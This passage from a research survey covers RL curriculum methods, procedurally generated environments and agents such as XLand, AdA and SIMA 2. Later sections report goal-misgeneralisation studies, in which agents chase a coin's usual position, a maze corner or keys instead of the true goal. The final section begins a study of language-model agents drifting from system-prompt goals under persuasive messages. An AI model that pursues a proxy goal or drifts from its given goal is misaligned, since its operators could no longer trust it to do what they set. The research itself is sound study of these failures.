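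To test these estimates, Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 JaxNav levels, with equal numbers in ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They compared each level's score with its "learnability", defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored highly. With either estimate, the agent therefore spent much of its training on levels where it had little left to learn.

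Rutherford and colleagues then chose levels by learnability directly. Their method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. They evaluated each agent on 10,000 randomly sampled solvable levels, then retested it on the ones where it did worst. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success rates over the whole sample, but agents trained with this method did better on their worst levels. With several robots, the method beat the others more generally.

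Rutherford and colleagues also tried an idealised version of regret, which used only solvable levels and scored them by the agent's failure rate. It performed about as well as learnability in single-robot JaxNav. This suggests that regret can work when researchers can measure it, and it is compatible with the stagnation result, which depends on levels where an agent cannot reduce its regret. However, this method requires knowing which levels are solvable. When they allowed unsolvable levels, scoring by failure rate performed poorly because it favoured those levels.

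Learnability has a different weakness. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is zero for any level on which the agent never succeeds, including levels the agent could eventually learn to solve. Minimal criterion coevolution had a similar problem because it deleted mazes that no current network could solve. POET partly avoids this by accepting courses on which a walker makes some progress. This requires a reward for partial success, whereas learnability's p(1 − p) formula applies only when the outcome is success or failure.

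Researchers still disagree on how to choose levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) accepts the criticism of regret estimates and uses learnability instead. *PACE* (2026) argues that PAIRED tends to select levels beyond the agent's current ability and that errors in the agent's predictions distort the scores in level replay and ACCEL. PACE instead temporarily updates the agent on each level and scores the level by how the agent's parameters change.

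### Opponents as the environment

An algorithm can also create new challenges by generating opponents, as when agents play hide-and-seek against each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) does this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. A warrior's code is stored in this shared memory, so an opponent can overwrite it. A warrior dies when all of its processes have run into an instruction that terminates them. Some warriors scatter these instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for an enemy before attacking.

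Digital Red Queen is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms have to keep evolving just to maintain their fitness relative to other evolving organisms. It begins with one warrior and evolves a second to beat it. It then evolves a third to do well in a battle with both, and so on, without changing the earlier champions. The rules and the size of the memory stay fixed, so only the opponents vary.

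In each round, the large language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. The system sorts them into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best warrior in each cell. This preserves unusual designs that may become useful later. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that only the best warrior survived, performance fell.

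A warrior's fitness depends on how long it survives and how few others survive with it. In a two-warrior battle, the warriors share two units of fitness, spread evenly over 80,000 time steps. If one dies halfway through, each gets 0.5 for the first half and the survivor gets 1 for the second, so the final scores are 1.5 and 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Before any evolution, a warrior written by the language model beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average. After evolution, the collection of specialists beat or tied with 283 of the 294 (96.3%), and beat 89.1% outright. But a single specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. Because every opponent had a warrior evolved specifically against it, the collective score measures how reliably the method can counter a known opponent. POET's solved courses are limited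 evidence for a similar reason, since a capable population need not contain a capable individual.

The full experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human warrior and lasting many rounds. Kumar and colleagues measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human warriors that it beat or tied with in one-on-one battles, without further evolution. Average generality rose over the rounds. One of the strongest warriors, which the researchers chose as an example, beat 80.1% of the human warriors and beat or tied with 84.5%.

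A long list of opponents should favour generalists, since a warrior that could beat only the latest champion would do badly against the others. But generality also rose when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. Kumar and colleagues conclude that even a small set of opponents creates pressure towards generality if it keeps changing. Later warriors may also have been more general because they built on a longer search, since each round could start from all the earlier champions. The paper does not compare them with warriors from an equally long search against one fixed opponent, a comparison that would help to separate the effect of changing opponents from that of more optimisation.

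Facing more past opponents had a clearer effect on cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Warriors that faced up to ten previous champions produced 77% fewer cycles than those that faced only one. Without earlier opponents to beat, a lineage can keep changing by rediscovering old strategies, much as the hosts in Avida could have escaped their parasites by alternating between two easy functions.

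The champions from different runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human warriors, though their code did not. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits through different genetic changes. Warriors that started many processes tended to do best, perhaps because an enemy has to stop every one of them, and the champions may have converged partly on this strategy. The convergence was weak and visible only in statistics over many runs. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

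Kumar and colleagues' warriors became more general but less diverse in their behaviour, whereas POET accumulated a variety of specialists. This is probably largely because a walker in POET can keep its place by doing well on one course, while a warrior that faces many past champions has to cope with all of them in the same battle.

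## Reinforcement learning in large procedurally generated worlds

For years, researchers usually tested reinforcement learning agents in the environments where the agents had trained. A high score could mean that an agent had learned to play the game or that it had memorised the right moves. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) used procedural generation to distinguish the two. A program builds levels at random, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

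### CoinRun and Procgen

Their game, CoinRun, has a character that starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. They tried two kinds of neural network, one with three layers and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents completed:

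| Training levels | Three layers: training levels | Three layers: new levels | Deeper: training levels | Deeper: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

All the agents trained for 256 million time steps, so the improvement on new levels came from variety rather than extra practice. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels encountered about two million, most of them once. An agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, assuming its episodes were about as long.

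The network also mattered. With 100 training levels, the three-layer network and the deeper one both completed about two thirds of the new levels. With 4,000, the deeper network had nearly closed the gap between training and test performance, but the three-layer network had not. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network as well as the game. As the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest, variety helps to the extent that the learner picks up what the levels have in common.

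Cobbe and colleagues could also reduce overfitting without adding levels. With 500 training levels, it helped to penalise large connection strengths or to hide random patches of the screen. Randomness in the agent's behaviour helped more, whether the researchers replaced some of its actions with random ones or rewarded it for being less predictable. (Random noise had only delayed overfitting in the gene networks of Kouvaris and colleagues.)

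Some games required far more levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 16,000 mazes completed 99.2% of those mazes but 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed when agents trained on about 128,000 mazes.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels themselves, which is unusual because larger training sets are normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues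 attribute this improvement to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum.

They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, like those in many older video games. An agent moved to the next level when it succeeded and went back to the start when it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then put levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

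These experiments give the clearest evidence that variety improves performance on new levels, because they hold the amount of training constant. But the generality is narrow, since each agent learned one game in which only layouts, appearances and the placement of objects varied. Adding levels also cannot remove a regularity that all of them share, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues later used the coin's position to test what CoinRun agents had learned to pursue.

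### How XLand varies the task

Stooke and colleagues wanted an agent that could play games it had never practised, so they varied the games as well as the layouts. In XLand, players with a first-person view move around a landscape of floors and ramps that contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other briefly removes an object or a player from the world.

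A goal in XLand is a logical formula. Its basic parts, called predicates, are statements about the current state of the world that are either true or false, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me". The system joins predicates with "and" to form an option, and joins options with "or" to form a goal. At every time step, the reward is

r = max over options ( min over the predicates in that option )

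where a true predicate counts as 1 and a false one as 0. For example, suppose the goal is to hold the purple sphere near the black cube, or else to see the opponent. A player who holds the sphere but has wandered away from the cube gets min(1, 0) = 0 from the first option. If the opponent is in view, the second option gives 1, so the reward is 1. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player who satisfies its goal for 500 of them collects 500.

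Each player in a game has one assigned goal. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight. Players who share a goal have to cooperate. No player can see another player's goal.

Stooke and colleagues calculate that XLand has more than 10³⁷ two-player games, given about 200 predicates and three options of three predicates each. This number overstates XLand's variety, because all the games use the same few relations (near, on, seeing, holding and their opposites) among a small set of objects, and many differ only in colour.

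### Choosing tasks and training in generations

Many of these tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent at any moment. Before using a task, the system runs it ten times with the agent and ten times with a control policy that acts at random. It accepts the task if the agent seldom scores highly but reliably beats the control, and the control does badly. One possible setting requires the agent to beat the control by at least 2 points out of 900 in all ten attempts. This rules out tasks where the agent has made no progress, but very little progress is enough.

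The thresholds for accepting tasks also changed during training. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compared them on a separate set of tasks. If one agent did at least as well as another on every measure and better on at least one, a copy of its network and thresholds replaced the other's, with small random changes to the thresholds. Reinforcement learning trained each agent, while an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the thresholds that determined which tasks it trained on.

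The agents trained in five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, an agent earned reward each time it made its goal true or made it false again. This encouraged agents to change the world around them. The ordinary reward discourages exploration, because an agent that disturbs things may lose reward it is already collecting. The last three generations trained on this ordinary reward.

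The researchers tested this process by removing parts of it. In an experiment like the third generation, choosing tasks without regard to the agent's progress lowered performance by about 65% after 20 billion steps. In an experiment like the first, agents with neither task selection nor the flipping reward learned nothing useful. Stooke and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks does not succeed in XLand. The evidence is good because the agents they compared had the same amount of training, but it applies only to their learning algorithm and budget. In CoinRun, random levels were enough because nearly every level taught the agent something.

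### Results in XLand

The main test used 11,746 tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, made by combining 1,678 pairings of a world and a game with seven different co-players each. To make scores comparable, the researchers divided each one by an estimate of the best achievable score. They based this estimate on the strongest mixture of agents they had trained, so an agent can score above 100%.

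After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of the tasks. Its median score was 79%, and it scored at least 23% on nine tenths of the tasks. After five generations, the best agent earned some reward on 95% of the tasks, its median score was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on nine tenths of them. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which the final agent never earned any reward and judged them impossible even for a human, usually because they required making the other player hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

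The agent therefore earned reward on every test task that could be done, but it could do so by satisfying its goal for one step out of 900. The 10th percentile is more informative because it shows that the agent rarely did badly compared with other agents from the same project, though the optimal scores are unknown.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, some of which the training program could never have produced. One put the target on a higher floor without a ramp, although every training world had ramps where players needed them. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. This may not have been planning, since the researchers note that the agent may throw things out of habit when it does not know what to do. The agent failed other tasks that required several ramps.

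Another task placed a chasm between the agent and its target. The agent walked into the chasm and got stuck. The training worlds had contained no places a player could not escape. In a third task, the co-player followed the agent everywhere, but the agent did not discover that it could lead the co-player to the required floor. It learned to do so after 100 million more steps of practice on that task, which took about 30 minutes.

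This further training helped on many of the handwritten tasks. On average, the agent went from 39% to 77% of the maximum conceivable reward, while agents trained from scratch for the same 100 million steps reached about 9%. But the experienced agent had already been through five generations of training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether varied training is better than an equal amount of practice on the task itself.

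### Stated goals

The XLand agent receives its goal as an input at every step. In one experiment, Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent scored almost as well as one that started with the new goal. An agent that pursued the same outcome regardless of its goal input would have failed.

This is good evidence that the agent can pursue many goals when they are stated, but it doesn't show which goal an agent would form without being told. CoinRun agents receive no description of their goal and have to infer one from the reward. In XLand, the formula removes most of the ambiguity about the goal. Because formulas change from task to task, an agent that always pursued the same goal would get little reward.

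Agents sometimes pursued a precisely stated goal in ways one might not expect. In a task called Stop Rolling, the agent earned reward whenever a sphere was neither touching the bottom floor nor in its grip. The fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, collecting reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent did better by throwing the sphere up a slope and often trapping it between its own body and a wall, which earned reward for the rest of the episode.

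### Adapting within an episode

An agent cannot do well on its first try at a task that depends on hidden facts. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA to discover such facts by trial and error. They added rules to XLand that replace certain objects with others, and hid some of these rules from the player.

Suppose the goal is to hold a purple pyramid, but the world doesn't contain one. Bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube turns the pair into a purple pyramid, while bringing the sphere near a white cube makes both disappear. A player who doesn't know the rules may try the white cube first and lose the sphere. After 10 to 40 seconds the world resets, and the player can try the black cube.

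AdA keeps its memory when the world resets, and it observes the reward it receives, which the original XLand agent did not. During training, it got one to six trials at each task before the researchers cleared its memory and gave it another. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network over billions of steps, favouring versions that used early trials to do better in later ones. During the test, the network's connections stayed fixed, so any improvement came from what AdA remembered. This arrangement, known as meta-reinforcement learning, is closer to biology than ordinary reinforcement learning because a slow process produces a fast learner, although it still has no genomic bottleneck.

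Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On more than 80% of the tasks, its score on the last trial was higher when it had more trials. They also compared it with people on 30 handwritten tasks, and AdA and the people improved at similar rates from trial to trial. The people complained of lag in the controls, so the rates of improvement are a better basis for comparison than the scores. Some people solved a task that required using one object to move another. AdA could not, and such situations were extremely rare in its training.

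They then varied one part of the training at a time:

- **Number of tasks.** AdA did better when it could draw on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million, and the difference was greater for a larger network.
- **Size of the network.** Scores rose as the main part of the network grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters (its adjustable connection strengths), especially when AdA had several trials. The larger networks had the same number of training steps but used more computation, and for a given amount of computation the largest was not always the best.
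- **Length of memory.** Scores also rose as the memory grew from about 600 to 4,200 time steps, even on tests that lasted only 1,500 steps.

The 200 million tasks in the first result's smaller pool are not directly comparable to the 10,000 levels that were enough for Procgen, because they combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. The larger pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, so the number of tasks grew 125-fold while the numbers of distinct worlds and games each grew only about tenfold. Additional variety still helped at this scale, but the experiment doesn't show whether worlds or games mattered more. Bauer and colleagues used a single random starting network for these comparisons because they had seen little difference between repeated runs.

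Variety helped only in combination with suitable task selection, memory and training. When the researchers drew tasks uniformly from the pool instead of choosing suitable ones, AdA did much worse. With a simpler kind of memory, it failed to adapt. The largest network did worse than one less than a tenth of its size when both were trained from scratch. It overtook the smaller network only if it began by imitating an already trained agent.

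The limits of AdA's ability to adapt reflected its training. When trained with up to six trials per task, it stopped improving at about 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained it with up to 24 trials and gave it a longer memory, it continued to improve in episodes of more than 30 minutes. Showing it a demonstration in the first trial also helped, though it had never trained with demonstrations. Human demonstrations were very effective in some of the handwritten tasks, but in others they could not make up for what was missing from the training tasks.

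### Different machines with one rule

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) took nearly the opposite approach to XLand, keeping the goal the same everywhere and varying the physical problem, including the agent's body. Every level is a two-dimensional scene made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. It gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus a small reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer.

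The same rule can require very different skills. If the green shape is part of a body with legs, the agent has to walk. If it is a loose ball, the agent may have to grasp it or hit it with a flipper, as in pinball. The generator builds levels by adding shapes at random, and discards those where the green shape reaches the blue one if the agent does nothing. Many of the remaining levels are impossible, so Matthews and colleagues chose levels by learnability, the measure that favours levels an agent solves about half the time. In preliminary runs, the regret-based methods they tried did no better than training on random levels.

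Matthews and colleagues trained agents on three sizes of scene, for 5 billion steps each, and tested them on 74 hand-designed levels. The agent for small scenes solved most of its test levels without further training. The agent for medium scenes solved some, and the one for large scenes improved slowly and unevenly. They suggest that larger random scenes are more often impossible to solve, so the agent can learn from fewer of them. If they are right, adding more random parts to an environment can make training less varied in practice, because a smaller share of the levels is usable.

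The test levels were new to the agents, but the random generator could have produced any of them. They are a harder test than a random sample from the generator, because a person designed each one to require a recognisable skill, such as balancing a pole. They are still easier than the XLand chasm task, which violated an assumption that had held throughout training.

Matthews and colleagues also trained the general agent further on difficult levels. It learned them with far less practice than agents that started from scratch, and solved some that those agents could not. As with XLand, the general agent had a large head start from its earlier training. But on levels where direct training made no progress, more of it might not have helped, so these levels are better evidence that varied experience itself was useful. They resemble the obstacle courses that POET solved and direct optimisation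 did not.

### Unfamiliar games and pretrained knowledge

XLand and Kinetix agents are each trained and tested in a single simulator, with the same physics and controls. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) went further in *SIMA 2*, testing an agent in commercial video games that it had not trained on. Like a human player, SIMA 2 sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. It takes instructions in ordinary language. It trained on three research environments and seven commercial games.

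SIMA 2, however, started from Gemini, Google's large language model, which had already learned from text and images on the internet. The SIMA Team then trained it on recordings of people playing games and on examples of reasoning and dialogue written by another Gemini model. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check.

The researchers tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft and in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. They had kept both games out of this training. In each, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1. In Minecraft, it completed at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with 2 for SIMA 1. People who had played other video games but neither of these succeeded at their first attempt on about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks,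 so the tasks were not easy. SIMA 2 also followed a person's instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes of a third new game, The Gunk, but the researchers did not measure a success rate there.

These results show broader generality than those from XLand, but its source is less clear. The internet contains a great deal of writing about Minecraft, and the SIMA Team included the game partly to test whether SIMA 2 could use Gemini's existing knowledge of it. ASKA is a stricter test because it became available only in June 2024, though it shares activities such as crafting and gathering with the training games. The comparison with SIMA 1 does not isolate the effect of varied training either, because SIMA 2 started from a model with much more knowledge.

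The SIMA Team also tested Gemini models that had not been trained on games. In the ten training environments, a small model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and a larger one on 7.0%, despite considerable work on their instructions. Pretrained knowledge was therefore not enough for acting in these worlds without training on games. Measuring how much the variety of games contributed would require training the same Gemini model for equally long on one game and on ten, then comparing the results in ASKA.

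As SIMA 2 improved at games, it got worse at other tasks. After all its training, it scored about 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, 20% lower on science questions and 8% lower on programming. The SIMA Team call this a minor regression, but the drops in mathematics and science seem more than minor. The decline resembles the loss of unused functions in Avida, although the researchers had tried to prevent it by mixing some of Gemini's original training data into the new training.

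### Learning in new worlds without human demonstrations

SIMA 2 can also keep learning in an unfamiliar game. Given the current scene, one Gemini model proposes a task that the agent could probably do, such as gathering berries. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a recording of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The SIMA Team then train SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts.

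They first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, so that scores could not improve just because Gemini proposed easier ones. Scores rose over successive rounds, eventually exceeding 50 on the whole list and human players' scores on some tasks. SIMA 2 had practised in ASKA by then, so these scores measure how well it can learn a new game, whereas its earlier results there measured zero-shot performance.

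The SIMA Team also describe self-improvement in worlds produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a description or an image. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulators, but it could find its way to places in Genie 3's realistic streets and landscapes. The evidence for this consists of examples, mostly of navigation, without success rates, so it is weaker than the evidence from ASKA.

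In such a system, models can supply the world, the task and the reward, so people do not have to build each environment. POET also generated its own challenges, but its simulator measured directly how far a walker had travelled, whereas SIMA 2's reward during self-improvement is another model's judgement of a video. The SIMA Team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. If the scores no longer match human preferences in less familiar worlds, further training will improve the scores without necessarily making the agent better at the tasks.

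## Tests of which goal a trained agent has learned

Researchers can test which goal an agent has learned from reward alone. They train it in levels where two goals call for the same behaviour, then place it in levels where the goals conflict to see which one it pursues, and check that it is still competent there.

Langosco and colleagues identify two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Some proxy goal must correlate with the reward in training but diverge from it later. Training must also be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, since otherwise it will memorise sequences of actions.

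### Coins, cheese and keys

The CoinRun agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent learned to run there. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place, the agent was still good at avoiding obstacles but generally ran past the coin.

The share of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because an agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a trivial program that switched at random between three rightward movements got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits.

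Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and made the coin invisible to check for accidental successes. Their agent's reward hardly changed, so it had probably not been steering towards the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have had a weak influence.

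They also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, far more often than chance. The training reward fitted "line" and "yellow" equally well, so this choice is a failure only if the designers meant "line" and not "yellow".

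In a third environment, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the trial trying to reach the keys that the screen displayed as its inventory. The agent pursued keys for their own sake, though they were only a means to reward, and Langosco and colleagues compare this to the way people pursue food or love.

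### Which variation fixes the goal

These CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues' deeper network had needed to do well on new levels. But the coin's position, the feature that separated the two goals, never varied.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much less common, and it fell further as they raised the percentage. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level instead of how often it moved. When they spread coin positions evenly over the last 20% of each training level, the agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the test levels. The coins were still near the end, but in most levels they were not right at it, so the agents often had evidence about which goal earned the reward.

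Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of the maze and gradually enlarged the region. The agent improved on fully random mazes, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The feature that separates two goals need not be a location. Shah and colleagues give examples in which it was something else:

- **Time.** An agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. Agents that trained in episodes of 100 steps experienced monster-free periods and did not make this mistake.
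- **Other players.** An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe the penalties it was receiving, but it did not change course.
- **The form of the question.** The language model Gopher received ten examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?"

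In each case the missing variation is obvious in hindsight, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to anticipate because so many features of any training environment stay fixed. They also point out that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so these examples are poor evidence of how common it is. The agent with the misleading partner is better evidence on this point, because nobody built it to demonstrate the failure.

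Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without adding rewarded examples. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and an algorithm then proposed two reward functions that fitted the original training. A person chose the correct one from a pair of pictures. After 100,000 steps of practice with this estimated reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates reached 65.4%. These agents had experience of the altered levels, so this is not a zero-shot comparison with the original agent. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result harder to check. Still, if an algorithm can find the right two candidate goals, a person only has to answer one question to choose between them.

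### Two theorems about proxy goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that how often the goals have to conflict in training depends on whether training maximises average return or minimises the worst regret (the shortfall from the best possible return).

Levels can be classified by comparing a true goal with a proxy. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For example, if the true goal is to reach the cheese, the proxy is to reach the corner, and the cheese is in the corner, then the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than some amount C, so training in that level can penalise the policy.

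Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it is elsewhere. Its average in training is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the maximum could settle on this policy. If 90% of levels are distinguishing after training, the mouse's average falls to 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10.

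The first theorem generalises the example. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and β of those in deployment, when the agent is in use. Training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true return there. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

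This theorem shows only that a bad policy can pass. A policy that seeks the cheese may also pass, and which one the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of its network and learning algorithm.

The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret. For each policy, an adversary picks the mixture of levels that maximizes its expected regret, and training accepts any policy whose regret against this adversary is within ε of the lowest achievable. Every accepted policy then comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels there. In the example, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the corner-seeking mouse would have a regret of 1. If ε is 0.01, training must reject this mouse, and any accepted policy will score at least 0.99 times the cheese's value in deployment.

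The agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, and the lowest achievable regret is zero. An acceptable policy therefore has a regret of at most ε on the worst possible mixture of levels, and so also on the mixture in deployment.

If the agent cannot see everything relevant, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the regret the agent cannot avoid. Beukman and colleagues studied this problem in T-shaped mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a method like theirs could address it. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels.

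Designers need to be able to generate levels that expose the proxy and to reward the agent correctly in them, but they don't have to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it. Both are easy when the task is finding cheese, but a designer who has never thought of moving the cheese may build a generator that can't move it. The reward can also be wrong. If the program rewarded the agent for reaching the corner because the designer assumed the cheese would be there, training in levels where the cheese is elsewhere would reinforce the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

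### Grid-world results

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column of the table shows roughly what share was necessary to prevent goal misgeneralisation when they drew training levels at random:

| Task | Goals mostly agree | Goals mostly conflict | Share needed |
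|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well in levels where the goals agreed. Where the goals conflicted, they remained competent but reached the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys. The 2% that greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun would not have been enough in two of these tasks.

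The researchers then used level replay and ACCEL, which save levels with high estimated regret and train on them again. These methods usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling, which is consistent with the second theorem. In the corner task, all of them prevented goal misgeneralisation when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower percentages.

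The most reliable combination was ACCEL with exact regret, for which the researchers used a path-finding program to compute the best possible return. It was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one level in 100,000. ACCEL's edits in these runs could copy and alter a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one, so when the share was zero it had none to edit. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented the failure even at zero.

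The results were worse when regret was estimated from the agent's own best attempts. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. An agent rarely achieves a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimated best return is too low and the level seems to offer little to learn. Rutherford and colleagues had already found estimates of regret to be unreliable, and the guarantee is of limited use until researchers have better ones.

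The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run, because they played extra levels to estimate regret. The extra running time does not explain their advantage, at least in the dish task, where the researchers extended random sampling from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising, which fits the first theorem if longer training reduces ε. When distinguishing levels were rarer, the agents still did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million steps.

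Part of the failure in the dish task came from an inductive bias that the researchers had deliberately built in. The agent's input repeated the dish's position six times but gave the cheese's position only once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers included the dish's position only once, even agents trained on random levels were fairly robust at small shares.

### Goal drift over long runs

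When a CoinRun agent runs past the coin, its policy is the same as at the end of training, and the level reveals which goal the agent learned. Goal drift, by contrast, happens during a run, and researchers have measured it in language models that act as agents. The model's network stays fixed, but its actions depend on its context, which grows as instructions, messages and previous actions are added.

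Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to tell each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required buying different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, each model received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never instructed it to switch.

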